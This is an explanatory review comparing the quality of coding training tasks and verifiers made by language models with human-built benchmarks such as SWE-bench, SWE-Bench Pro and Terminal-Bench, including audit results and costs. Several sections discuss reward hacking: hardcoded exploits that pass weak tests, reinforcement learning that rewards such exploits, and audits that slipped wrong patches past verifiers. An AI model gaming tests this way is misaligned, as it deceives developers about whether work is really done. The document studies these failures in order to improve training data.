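# Quality of coding tasks and verifiers made by language models, compared with human-built ones

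## What a coding task is made of and who writes each part

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools such as a command line and a file editor, taking many steps to finish one job. Developers train these agents on programming jobs called training tasks. The model attempts each task inside an isolated copy of some software, and an automatic check scores the result. The first large collections of tasks came from the recorded work of human programmers. Language models now write parts of many tasks, sometimes only the wording of a bug report and sometimes everything, including the check. How their work compares with human-built tasks depends on the part, so this section describes the parts first.

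### The parts of a task

Take an invented example. A small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text such as "2h" into a number of seconds. The function reads the first number and unit and ignores the rest, so "1h30m" comes out as 3,600 seconds instead of 5,400. A training task built around this bug has five parts:

- The environment is the repository (the project's code and its history) in its faulty state, inside a container, an isolated system where the code and its tests can run.
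- The description is the text that the agent receives: "`parse_duration` drops the minutes. For `1h30m` I get 3600 and expected 5400."
- A fail-to-pass test checks that "1h30m" gives 5,400. It fails on the starting code and passes once the agent fixes the bug.
- Further tests, which the literature calls pass-to-pass tests, must keep passing. Here they check that "2h" still gives 7,200 and that empty text still raises an error.
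- The reference solution is a patch, meaning a stored set of line changes, that makes the function go through every number and unit and add them up.

The two groups of tests together form the verifier, and an attempt earns the reward only if all of them pass. The reference solution is hidden from the agent and is there mainly to show that the task can be solved. If it fails the verifier, something is wrong with the task.

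Terminal tasks, in which an agent might configure a server or recover a damaged file, have the same parts in different files. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a layout in which a text file holds the instruction, a build recipe creates the container, a script carries out the reference solution, and private test files check the agent's work. *FACET* (2026), which presents a generator of terminal tasks, points out that a task can be unsolvable or wrongly graded if its parts rest on inconsistent assumptions. In the example above, this could happen if the description asked for minutes and the test expected seconds.

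### Two uses of a verifier

Developers use verifiers in training in two ways. In fine-tuning on selected trajectories, they have a model attempt many tasks, keep only the trajectories that pass, and train a model to imitate them. The attempts can come from a stronger "teacher" model or from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and each round of training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely.

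Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used one pool of 7,249 tasks from real projects for fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning. They ran an open model with 72 billion parameters ten times on each task and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, about one in eleven. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set of 500 human-checked tasks, from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The reward was 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, with a deduction for attempts that ran too long.

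The reinforcement learning step compares attempts at the same task with each other. Leaving aside the deduction for length, each attempt gets an "advantage",

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three attempts in ten pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. If all ten pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful in this kind of training only while its solve rate lies somewhere between 0 and 1 for the model at hand.

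The verifier can include more than tests. In the training run behind Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, a patch earned 1 if it passed a selected sample of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise, so a correct patch that ran too slowly earned nothing. (The DeepSWE benchmark, a set of human-authored tasks, is a different thing with the same name.)

A verifier mistake does different damage in trajectory selection than in reinforcement learning. When developers select trajectories, a wrong one that passes is a single bad example, and they can still screen it out. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, had a language model review 5,004 passing trajectories and kept 3,221. Reinforcement learning has no such screening step by default, so a wrong solution that passes earns a reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it when it returns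 to the task.

### From human-authored to synthesized tasks

People write some coding tasks entirely from scratch. A recent example is the DeepSWE benchmark from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories, and each task has a hand-written verifier that checks observable behavior and leaves the implementation open. *Terminal-World* (2026) gives the usual reason for automating this work, which is that the parts of a task depend on each other so tightly that making them by hand is too expensive to scale.

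Harvested tasks take less new work because programmers have already done most of it for other reasons. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established the usual method. It draws on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, where users report bugs and request features in "issues" and programmers propose changes in "pull requests", which a project merges if it accepts them. From 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, the researchers kept as candidates the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. The text of the issue became the task description, the pull request's changes to test files became the source of the verifier, and its remaining changes became the reference solution, or gold patch.

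Then they ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and kept only candidates with at least one test that went from failing to passing. They also discarded candidates whose tests called functions that only the gold patch introduced, since no solver could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests, with a mean of nine fail-to-pass tests each and a median of 51 further tests to protect existing behavior. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that human engineers later filtered out vague issues and overly strict tests to create SWE-bench Verified. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors that extend the format to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks.

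Harvesting can supply only a limited number of tasks, because most pull requests lack a linked issue or a new test, and old versions of software are hard to install. *SWE-bench* set up the installations by hand for each release version. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues) harvested 2,438 tasks for training. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the installation with a language model, but still got only 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 pull requests, and found a working installation for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

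Tasks also become less useful as training progresses. Before their second stage of reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues removed the tasks that the model already solved about two-thirds of the time, along with those it had never solved. As agents improve, more tasks become too easy, and developers need new, harder ones.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a more ambitious reason for synthesizing tasks. They argue that agents trained on human records mainly learn to replay and refine what human developers did, and that reliance on human curation is unlikely to scale indefinitely. The supply figures support the claim about scaling, but the claim about what agents learn is more speculative.

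### Who writes what

Tasks described as "synthesized" differ widely in which parts a model writes. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) breaks working code and has a model write the bug report. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from real code changes and has a model supply what the project's history lacks. In Self-play SWE-RL, one model both proposes and solves the tasks. In Meta-Task, used here as the example of terminal tasks that models write from scratch, an agent produces every part of the task.

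| System | Environment | Problem | Description | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues | People, for each release version | People: a real bug or feature request | People: the GitHub issue | People: tests from the pull request |
| SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues | An agent installs the project and a person checks | A model or program breaks working code | Model | People: the project's existing tests |
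| R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues | Partly by hand | People: a real code change | Model, working from the change and the test results | People where the change has tests, a model where it has none |
| Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues | Ready-made container | Model breaks working code | No prose: the solver gets the tests that the model had removed or weakened | People wrote the tests; a model selects them and writes the scripts that run them and read the results |
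| Meta-Task, Pan and colleagues | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Even in the last row, people did some of the work. The researchers supplied templates for 39 technical fields, ten writing styles and four levels of difficulty, and checked by hand the 100 example tasks that the agent could draw on.

SWE-smith's bugs are artificial, but Yang and colleagues created no new tests. The fail-to-pass tests are those in the project's own suite that break when the bug is added. If a wrong repair passes, the gap is in a suite that the project's developers wrote, so it shouldn't be counted as a flaw in model-written tests. A model can still contribute to the problem, for example by changing two behaviors of a function when the suite covers only one, or by leaving out of the bug report something that the tests require. SWE-smith also keeps the fail-to-pass tests in the repository, where the agent can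 read and run them as it works, while SWE-bench adds them only at grading.

### How a verifier goes wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong solution, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. Suppose an agent repairs `parse_duration` so that it reads hours and minutes but still drops seconds. The function now returns 5,400 for "1h30m" and passes every test, but this is a false acceptance because it is still wrong for "1h30m15s". If the tests also required an error with a particular name that appears only in the reference solution, they would falsely reject a correct repair that raised an ordinary error.

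An exploit is an attempt that earns the reward without doing what the task asks. The crudest one here would be a line that returns 5,400 whenever the input is exactly "1h30m". The verifier also accepts the repair that forgets seconds, but that repair is an honest near miss rather than an exploit. Some papers define exploits differently. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines its exploit rate as the share of sampled answers that are rewarded but incorrect, which would include the near miss.

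*Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports the share of wrong solutions that a verifier accepts and the share of correct ones that it rejects. Someone assembling training data needs to know the share of accepted trajectories that are wrong, which also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 20 attempts in 100 are correct, it accepts 18 of those and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted trajectories are wrong. On a harder task where only 2 attempts in 100 are correct, about 84% of the accepted trajectories are wrong.

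It also matters whether errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats them as random flips of the true verdict at fixed rates. Some errors are like this, such as those from tests that pass on one run and fail on the next, and Golubev and colleagues ran tests 50 times to remove these. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors do not average out over repeated attempts. This seems right for ordinary test suites. The line that returns 5,400 for "1h30m" will pass on every attempt, and reinforcement learning will keep rewarding it.

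### What there is to compare

Synthesized and human-built tasks can be compared on whether their verifiers accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. *CLI-Universe* (2026) argues that existing ways of generating terminal tasks raise volume but give limited guarantees of this correctness. Resistance to exploits is a separate quality, since a verifier that judges honest attempts well may still be easy to cheat. The *Tmax* (2026) pipeline uses a model to audit each verifier for both problems, looking for leaked answers as well as for weak checks and tests that do not match the instruction.

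Diversity is the range of projects, kinds of change and skills that a set of tasks covers. A set of fifty thousand variations on one mistake would have little diversity. Training value is how much an agent improves on a separate test after training on the tasks. Developers ultimately want this improvement, but it also depends on the starting model, the teacher and the number of trajectories, so a higher score does not by itself mean better tasks.

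Difficulty is usually measured by the solve rate of a stated agent, which makes it hard to separate from correctness. In Meta-Task the teacher model passed 35.6% of its attempts, and Pan and colleagues take this low figure as an indirect sign that the tasks are not trivial. They may well be right, but the solve rate also falls when a verifier rejects correct work or a description leaves out a requirement, and the solve rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

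## How often human-built tasks are themselves wrong

Several groups have reviewed human-built tasks and found faults in about three in ten tasks in two widely used collections, one harvested and one human-authored. They had to read the descriptions, the tests and the failed attempts, because a low solve rate can come from either a hard task or a faulty one. Most of the evidence concerns benchmarks, which developers use to test agents. Training sets are unlikely to be cleaner, because they usually get less scrutiny.

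### Faults in harvested tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports the earliest large check, in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague to be fair and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% failed the screening in all. OpenAI thinks the filter was probably too strict because one high rating was enough to discard a task, so the true share of unusable tasks was probably lower.

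One faulty task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the agent can't see. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the full set of tasks and 33% on the 500 screened tasks that became SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the screening seems to have removed impossible tasks rather than just hard ones.

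SWE-bench Verified still contains faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible.

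The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces details of one implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that show type hints. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function that is new in the gold patch and does not appear in the description. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check any behavior. SWE-bench's original filter should have removed such tasks, but this one evidently got through.

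In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. This can happen when a programmer makes several changes in one pull request. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the pull request fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description quotes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the bug described and still fail the tests. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

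The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, which were not a random sample of SWE-bench Verified. It comes to 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 were all sound. Tests that reject correct work will be concentrated among the tasks that a strong model keeps failing. The same concentration can occur in training, when developers keep only the tasks that their model finds hard. Selecting hard tasks is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong work, because tasks with such tests look easy.

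A task can be faulty even if models often solve it, because a model may have memorized the original fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave the approximate Django release that had added the parameter.

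OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from real code changes but have specifications that people wrote. It audited the benchmark in July 2026, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and OpenAI had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

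A task counted as broken if its tests were stricter than the description, if the description omitted or contradicted what the tests required, or if the tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose thin tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark; in the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%. Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so both totals may be too low.

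### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original benchmark. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things.

| Fault | Effect | Repaired | Discarded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 | The test expects the name `Sample`, while agents following the description report `Sample.app` |
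| Description contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 | The description declares one type of argument and the test supplies another |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 | A cache that stores nothing passes |
| Description gives away the solution | The task becomes too easy | 18 | 4 | The description names the block of code to change |
| Defect in the verifier or environment | The score depends on something other than the solution | 228 | 19 | An unrelated, unreliable test in the same file fails a correct patch |
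| Miscellaneous | Often none | 15 | 6 | New wording that fixes no defect |

Most of the difference comes from the fifth row. In 223 of its 228 repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to make the verifier run the relevant tests instead of every test in the project. Such a change can prevent crashes and timeouts, but many of the original verifiers probably gave the right verdict most of the time. Without the last two rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

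Language models did much of the search for flawed tasks. One audit compared each description with the tests and the gold patch, and a second checked failed attempts for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. Together they flagged 200 tasks, including 39 that only the second audit caught. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per flagged task. They rejected many flags, most often those claiming that a description gave away the solution. The 404 hours cover only the flagged tasks, not all 480, and most of the other edits came from a separate final review.

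The engineers required each description to state any behavior that a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch achieves it. They never altered a test to fit a description, and they set aside tasks with faulty tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the revised description. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than running the gold patch, which passes even when the description leaves out something essential.

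Dan and colleagues also found that each of the 642 remaining tasks was solved by at least one agent, so none is impossible. The repairs did less to fix tests that accept wrong solutions, because the engineers wrote almost no new tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) still got wrong patches past the verifiers of 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Harvested training tasks have the same faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym's tests accepted 484 wrong patches across 224 tasks. In three tasks, the pass-to-pass tests required the old behavior that the fix was supposed to change. The researchers added tests that reject 264 of the wrong patches. They could add none to 81 of the tasks, most often because every passing attempt was wrong, so they had no second correct solution to try a new test on. An agent trained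 on the passing attempts at such tasks would see only wrong patches.

### Faults in human-authored tasks

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source material. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often during long discussions, and they write tests to confirm one particular change. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 human-written terminal tasks, suggests that authors avoid only some of these faults even when they write the description and tests together to test agents.

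The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, audits with language models and a search for exploits before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 tasks, or 31%, and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the verifier disagreed. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the verifier required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention. Twelve tasks had broken after release because they relied on a package, website or online service that had changed. Eight gave the agent or the reference solution too little memory, disk space or time, because the task writers had based the limits on their own use. Some tasks had more than one fault.

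So human authors also leave out requirements, probably because they know what they meant. The 16 tasks with mismatches make up 18% of the benchmark. In SWE-Bench Pro, 156 tasks (21%) had an unstated or contradicted requirement, but the two audits differ too much in tasks and methods for a close comparison. Tests for unrelated work, as in the sympy example, are mainly a risk in harvested tasks, since someone writing a task has no reason to combine three jobs and describe only one. Changes in outside software can break both harvested and authored tasks.

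The mismatches also had the largest effect on scores. In five tasks, agents passed at most 15% of their attempts before repairs that centered on the verifier, and more than half afterward. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. Some agents' overall scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, although the ranking of the 19 agents changed little. In reinforcement learning, the old verifiers would have penalized those valid solutions.

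The hand-written verifiers of the DeepSWE benchmark go further in separating the tests from any one solution. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's tasks ask for changes that no project has merged, so no public fix exists for a model to remember. DeepSWE's developers wrote the verifiers from each task's specification and had a language model audit them as an independent judge. This appears to have made them better than inherited tests at rejecting wrong patches, since Rajan got wrong patches past 9 of 112.

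Vrdoljak and colleagues describe in more detail how they built their benchmark of 100 tasks. An engineer who knows a codebase first drafts a request and a grading plan, which a reviewer must approve before the engineer builds anything. The engineer then writes the solution and the grader, without AI help on the idea or the solution. The solution must score 100%, and the unchanged code must score zero. The engineer also runs a frontier model on the task five times and, if it scores zero every time, must check whether the grader is broken. A senior engineer reviews the result.

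For 35 of the 100 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, which is the most direct protection against tests that fit only the author's code. The team also picked its final tasks because current models found them hard, which can favor faulty tasks, as it did in SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has published an independent audit of the graders, though the team plans one.

Even experienced engineers do not always agree on what counts as correct. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks by staff-level engineers, each with an author and a reviewer. The team grades attempts against a written list of criteria because a single test suite would reject too many valid answers to open-ended requests. When two engineers judged the same attempts, they agreed on about 85% of the verdicts. The team has reworded about half of the requests since launch, mostly for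 tone.

### What careful work costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few especially complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. Several interviewees had more trouble with quality control than with finding experts. Contractors need supervision, and buyers worry that some secretly use language models to do the work.

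Writing tasks with the most care probably costs more than the usual range. For its FrontierCode benchmark, the company Cognition had maintainers of open-source projects write tasks for their own code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that they spent more than 40 hours on each task, which would cost more than $4,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. The company reports a false positive rate 81% below SWE-Bench Pro's. At the same hourly rate, the two hours that engineers spent on each flagged SWE-Bench Pro task would cost about $200. Barber and Denain also cite the company Mechanize's estimate that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task can waste more money in training than it cost to make.

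## Breaking working code to create repair tasks

Breaking working software takes far less work than writing repair tasks by hand or collecting existing ones. The original code becomes the reference solution and the project's tests become the verifier, so a model or a simple program only has to supply the bug and the bug report. SWE-smith is the best-documented system of this kind, and several later ones reuse its environments or methods.

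### SWE-smith's pipeline

To make tasks in the style of SWE-bench, researchers start from an old bug fix and then rebuild the software as it was at the time. Yang and colleagues instead first got the current version of each project running once, then put hundreds of bugs into it. They drew the projects from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and left out the 12 projects in SWE-bench. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, at an average cost of $0.72. One of the researchers then extracted the right commands from the agent's record and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. This took about 18 hours for 128 projects, and the researcher gave up on 17 others.

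All tasks from one project share this environment, so the full set of 50,137 tasks needs 295 gigabytes of storage. Yang and colleagues estimate that it would need 50 to 150 terabytes if every task had its own environment, as in SWE-bench.

Next, a model or a program makes candidate bugs, each a patch to the working code. The pipeline runs the project's tests on every candidate and keeps those that make at least one previously passing test fail. It drops any candidate that makes the tests run for more than two minutes. The pipeline kept half of the 100,074 candidates.

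Finally, a model writes a bug report from the patch, the code of one failing test chosen at random, and the output of the tests. It also gets a real GitHub issue to imitate and instructions to show how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause. In a small training comparison, these reports worked about as well as the original issues.

### Five ways to make a bug

The invented function `parse_duration`, in its repaired state, can illustrate the five methods. It correctly turns "1h30m" into 5,400 seconds.

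- **Modifying a function.** A model sees the working function and gets an instruction to add a subtle bug that will break a test. It might swap the multipliers for hours and minutes.
- **Rewriting a function.** A model sees the file without the function's body and writes the body again from the header and the docstring, a short note on what the function does. The prompt does not ask for a bug. The new version might return 0 for empty text, where the original raised an error.
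- **Altering the syntax tree.** A program parses the function into a tree of its parts and applies one of 13 kinds of change, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or turning a plus into a minus. If it deleted the loop in `parse_duration`, the function would return 0 for everything.
- **Combining bugs.** A program merges two to five bugs that have already broken a test, from the same file or from neighboring files.
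- **Undoing a past change.** A model sees the edits from an old pull request and the current version of the file, and rewrites the file as if nobody had made those edits.

| Method | Candidates that break a test | Tasks kept | Model cost per candidate | Median lines edited | Median failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 3 | 4 |
| Rewriting a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 24 | 4 |
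| Altering the syntax tree | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
| Undoing a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 14 | 3 |

The costs cover all candidates, including those the filter rejects. Dividing them by the yield gives a cost per kept task of about 0.7 cents for direct modification, 11 cents for rewriting and 16 cents for undoing changes. Undoing changes costs the most because the model has to write out whole files.

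A candidate bug fails the filter if it breaks no test, either because the code still works or because no test covers the fault. When the model rewrites a function, it often gets it right. Among the changes to the syntax tree, swapping the branches of a condition broke a test in 49% of attempts. Reordering the methods of a class did so in only about 2% (47 of 2,504), because their order seldom matters in Python. Combined bugs nearly always pass the filter because each part has already broken a test by itself.

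Yang and colleagues first tried to undo past changes by applying the old patches in reverse, but this failed for most of them because the surrounding code had moved. A language model handles the moved code better. As a check, the researchers tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the Django project and succeeded with 92. In 84 of these, exactly the same tests failed as in the original task, and in the other eight some of the tests no longer existed.

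These are the SWE-smith tasks most similar to harvested ones, because people found the original problem and wrote the fix. The method can also use pull requests that SWE-bench would discard because they lack a linked issue or a new test. Only 30% of the undone changes had a linked issue.

### The cost comparison on Flask

The dataset cost $1,360 in model use. About $1,000 went to creating the bugs, $160 to installing the projects, and $200 to writing reports for about 10,000 of the bugs. At the paper's average of 2.54 cents per report, reports for the remaining 40,000 would cost roughly $1,000 more.

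Yang and colleagues compare the labor on Flask, a web framework that is also in SWE-bench. With the SWE-bench method, 107 of 2,434 pull requests had a linked issue and new tests, and 11 became working tasks after an estimated 38 hours of human work, or about 207 minutes per task. With SWE-smith, setting up the project took 10 minutes, generating 402 candidates took 23 and testing them took 14. Those 47 minutes produced 267 tasks, or about 11 seconds per task. The model use cost $2.47, which the paper gives as $0.006 per task.

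The $0.006 is the cost per candidate. Each task that survived the filter cost about $0.009, and a bug report adds another $0.025. The times aren't quite comparable, because the 207 minutes are human labor and most of the 47 minutes are machine time. SWE-smith's time advantage looks even larger when only human work is counted, at about two seconds per task.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that it uses direct modification, which is the cheapest method that involves a model and was the least useful for training in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But even a task made by undoing an earlier change, including the report, costs less than 20 cents. Buyers usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a commissioned task, so the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion about cost.

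SWE-smith's bugs also break a much larger share of Flask's tests. Its 267 tasks break 422 of 474 tests, while the 11 SWE-bench tasks break 15 of 207. The larger number of tasks must explain some of this, but Yang and colleagues also attribute it to developers usually adding tests together with code that already works. Maintainers of a well-kept project will not merge a change that breaks such a test, so the project's history contains no fix that turns the test from failing to passing. Collecting tasks from pull requests therefore leaves most tests unused.

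### Which bugs are worth training on

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 tasks from each of them except combining and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them. They then fine-tuned separate copies of a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, on 507 passing trajectories from each method. Rewriting set this number because it gave the fewest passing trajectories. The students' scores on SWE-bench Verified were as follows:

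| Source of the bugs | Score |
|---|---|
| Modifying a function | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| Altering the syntax tree | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Rewriting a function | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Undoing a past change | 9.2% (±1.7) |

The paper does not define the error ranges. Taken at face value, the range for direct modification overlaps slightly with those for rewriting and the syntax tree, and ends just below the range for undone changes. The other three methods scored within three tasks of each other on a 500-task benchmark, too close to rank. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that directly requested bugs are worse, but no clear evidence that real changes are better than artificial ones. The experiment also tested only one weak student, using only fine-tuning, so the order could be different for a stronger model or in reinforcement learning.

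The syntax-tree changes did surprisingly well, given that they are also small and a model trained to rate difficulty rated them nearly as easy as the direct modifications. If easy bugs made poor training data, both methods should have done badly. Lack of variety may better explain why the direct modifications did worse, since the model mostly chose one kind of change, while the program spreads its edits over 13.

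### Why a request for a bug gives a shallow one

SWE-smith's prompt for direct modification gives the model three bug suggestions, picked at random each time from a list of nine that includes mishandling an empty list and shifting a loop by one. Yang and colleagues checked some of the results by hand and found that the large majority were simple assignment mistakes, such as swapping the values of two variables.

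The request and the filter together explain much of this. A model given the correct function can meet the request by spoiling one line, and the filter accepts the result if one test fails. Neither requires a deeper fault. In rewriting, the model isn't given the correct version. It makes errors where the docstring leaves something out or where its assumptions about the project are wrong, which is closer to how programmers make errors.

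Wei and colleagues found the same problem in self-play. Simply asking for bugs produced trivial edits, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and gave the worst training result of the three methods they compared.

A more demanding prompt can make the bugs harder, but not necessarily more varied. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to insert bugs that nobody could find just by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 later solved 54.6% of them, compared with 65.9% of a sample from SWE-smith. But when a model sorted the bugs into ten categories, most fell into two: stored information that goes out of date, and data that parts of a program share or change by mistake. All five examples in the prompt involved shared or changing data of this sort, so the agent seems to have followed them closely.

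*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) avoids hand-written suggestions by training a model on real bug fixes, so that it learns what kinds of bugs to make.

### Bugs as accidents of adding a feature

Sonwane and colleagues' main method collects bugs that an agent introduces by accident while adding a feature. Working in SWE-smith's 128 environments, the agent is told to choose a new feature, add it with related changes in at least two files, and leave existing functions intact. If an existing test fails when the agent has finished, the broken code becomes a task, and a model writes a bug report from the test output. According to a caption in the paper, the agent has to keep changing the code if no test fails, so bugs from those extra rounds would be less accidental than the rest.

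The patches add an average of 207 lines of code and 233 lines of documentation, compared with 9 and 4 for SWE-smith's. But these figures cover the whole feature, and the fault inside it may need only a short repair. The bugs are also spread more evenly over the ten categories than SWE-smith's, and their distribution resembles that of the human-written changes in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench.

To measure training value, Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 5,621 passing trajectories from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. They then trained each copy of this model on about 1,200 more trajectories from a single source and tested it three times on SWE-bench Verified.

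| Source of the extra trajectories | Solve rate of Claude Sonnet 4 on the source | Student's mean score | Tasks the student solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| Requested bugs | 54.6% | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| Bugs from added features | 41.4% | 51.9% | 39.4% |

Training on the feature bugs helped the student slightly more than training on an equal amount of R2E-Gym or SWE-smith data. The difference was 1.2 or 1.4 points, which is six or seven tasks out of 500. The two-point gain that the paper emphasizes is over the student with no extra training. Most of the benefit seems to be in consistency, because the share of tasks the student solved at least once in three runs was about the same for all the sources.

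When Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller student, with 14 billion parameters, further on feature bugs, its score fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same bugs raised it to 42.2% and the larger student to 52.4%, but the researchers did not try reinforcement learning on the other sources, so these gains can't be credited to the kind of bug. The best scores, 54.6% for the larger student and 45.3% for the smaller, came from training on all the data together, which also meant more data and more passes through it. The clearest result is that requested bugs were harder than SWE-smith's, but training on them did not raise the mean score.

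The method also depends on the agent making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues expect it to yield less as models improve, and suggest having the weaker student model add the features instead. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models probably break fewer tests when they add a feature.

### Larger rewrites and faults that span modules

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a whole dataset by emptying functions and entire classes in seven Python projects and having an open model rewrite them. For part of the dataset, they made a function's chance of selection proportional to the number of tests that run it, on the theory that heavily tested code matters more. Of 21,804 rewritten versions, 9,459 compiled and failed a test.

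Pham and colleagues compared these bugs with the harvested tasks of SWE-Gym. They trained a student model on 230 tasks from one source or the other, with up to three trajectories per task. The student solved 11.7% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench after training on synthesized tasks and 12.0% after training on harvested ones. It had solved 11.0% before training, so neither set helped much at this size. With all the data, it solved 15.3% after training on synthesized tasks and 13% after training on harvested ones, but there were almost four times as many synthesized tasks. These results support synthesis as a way to get more tasks, but they are weak evidence about whether each task is better.

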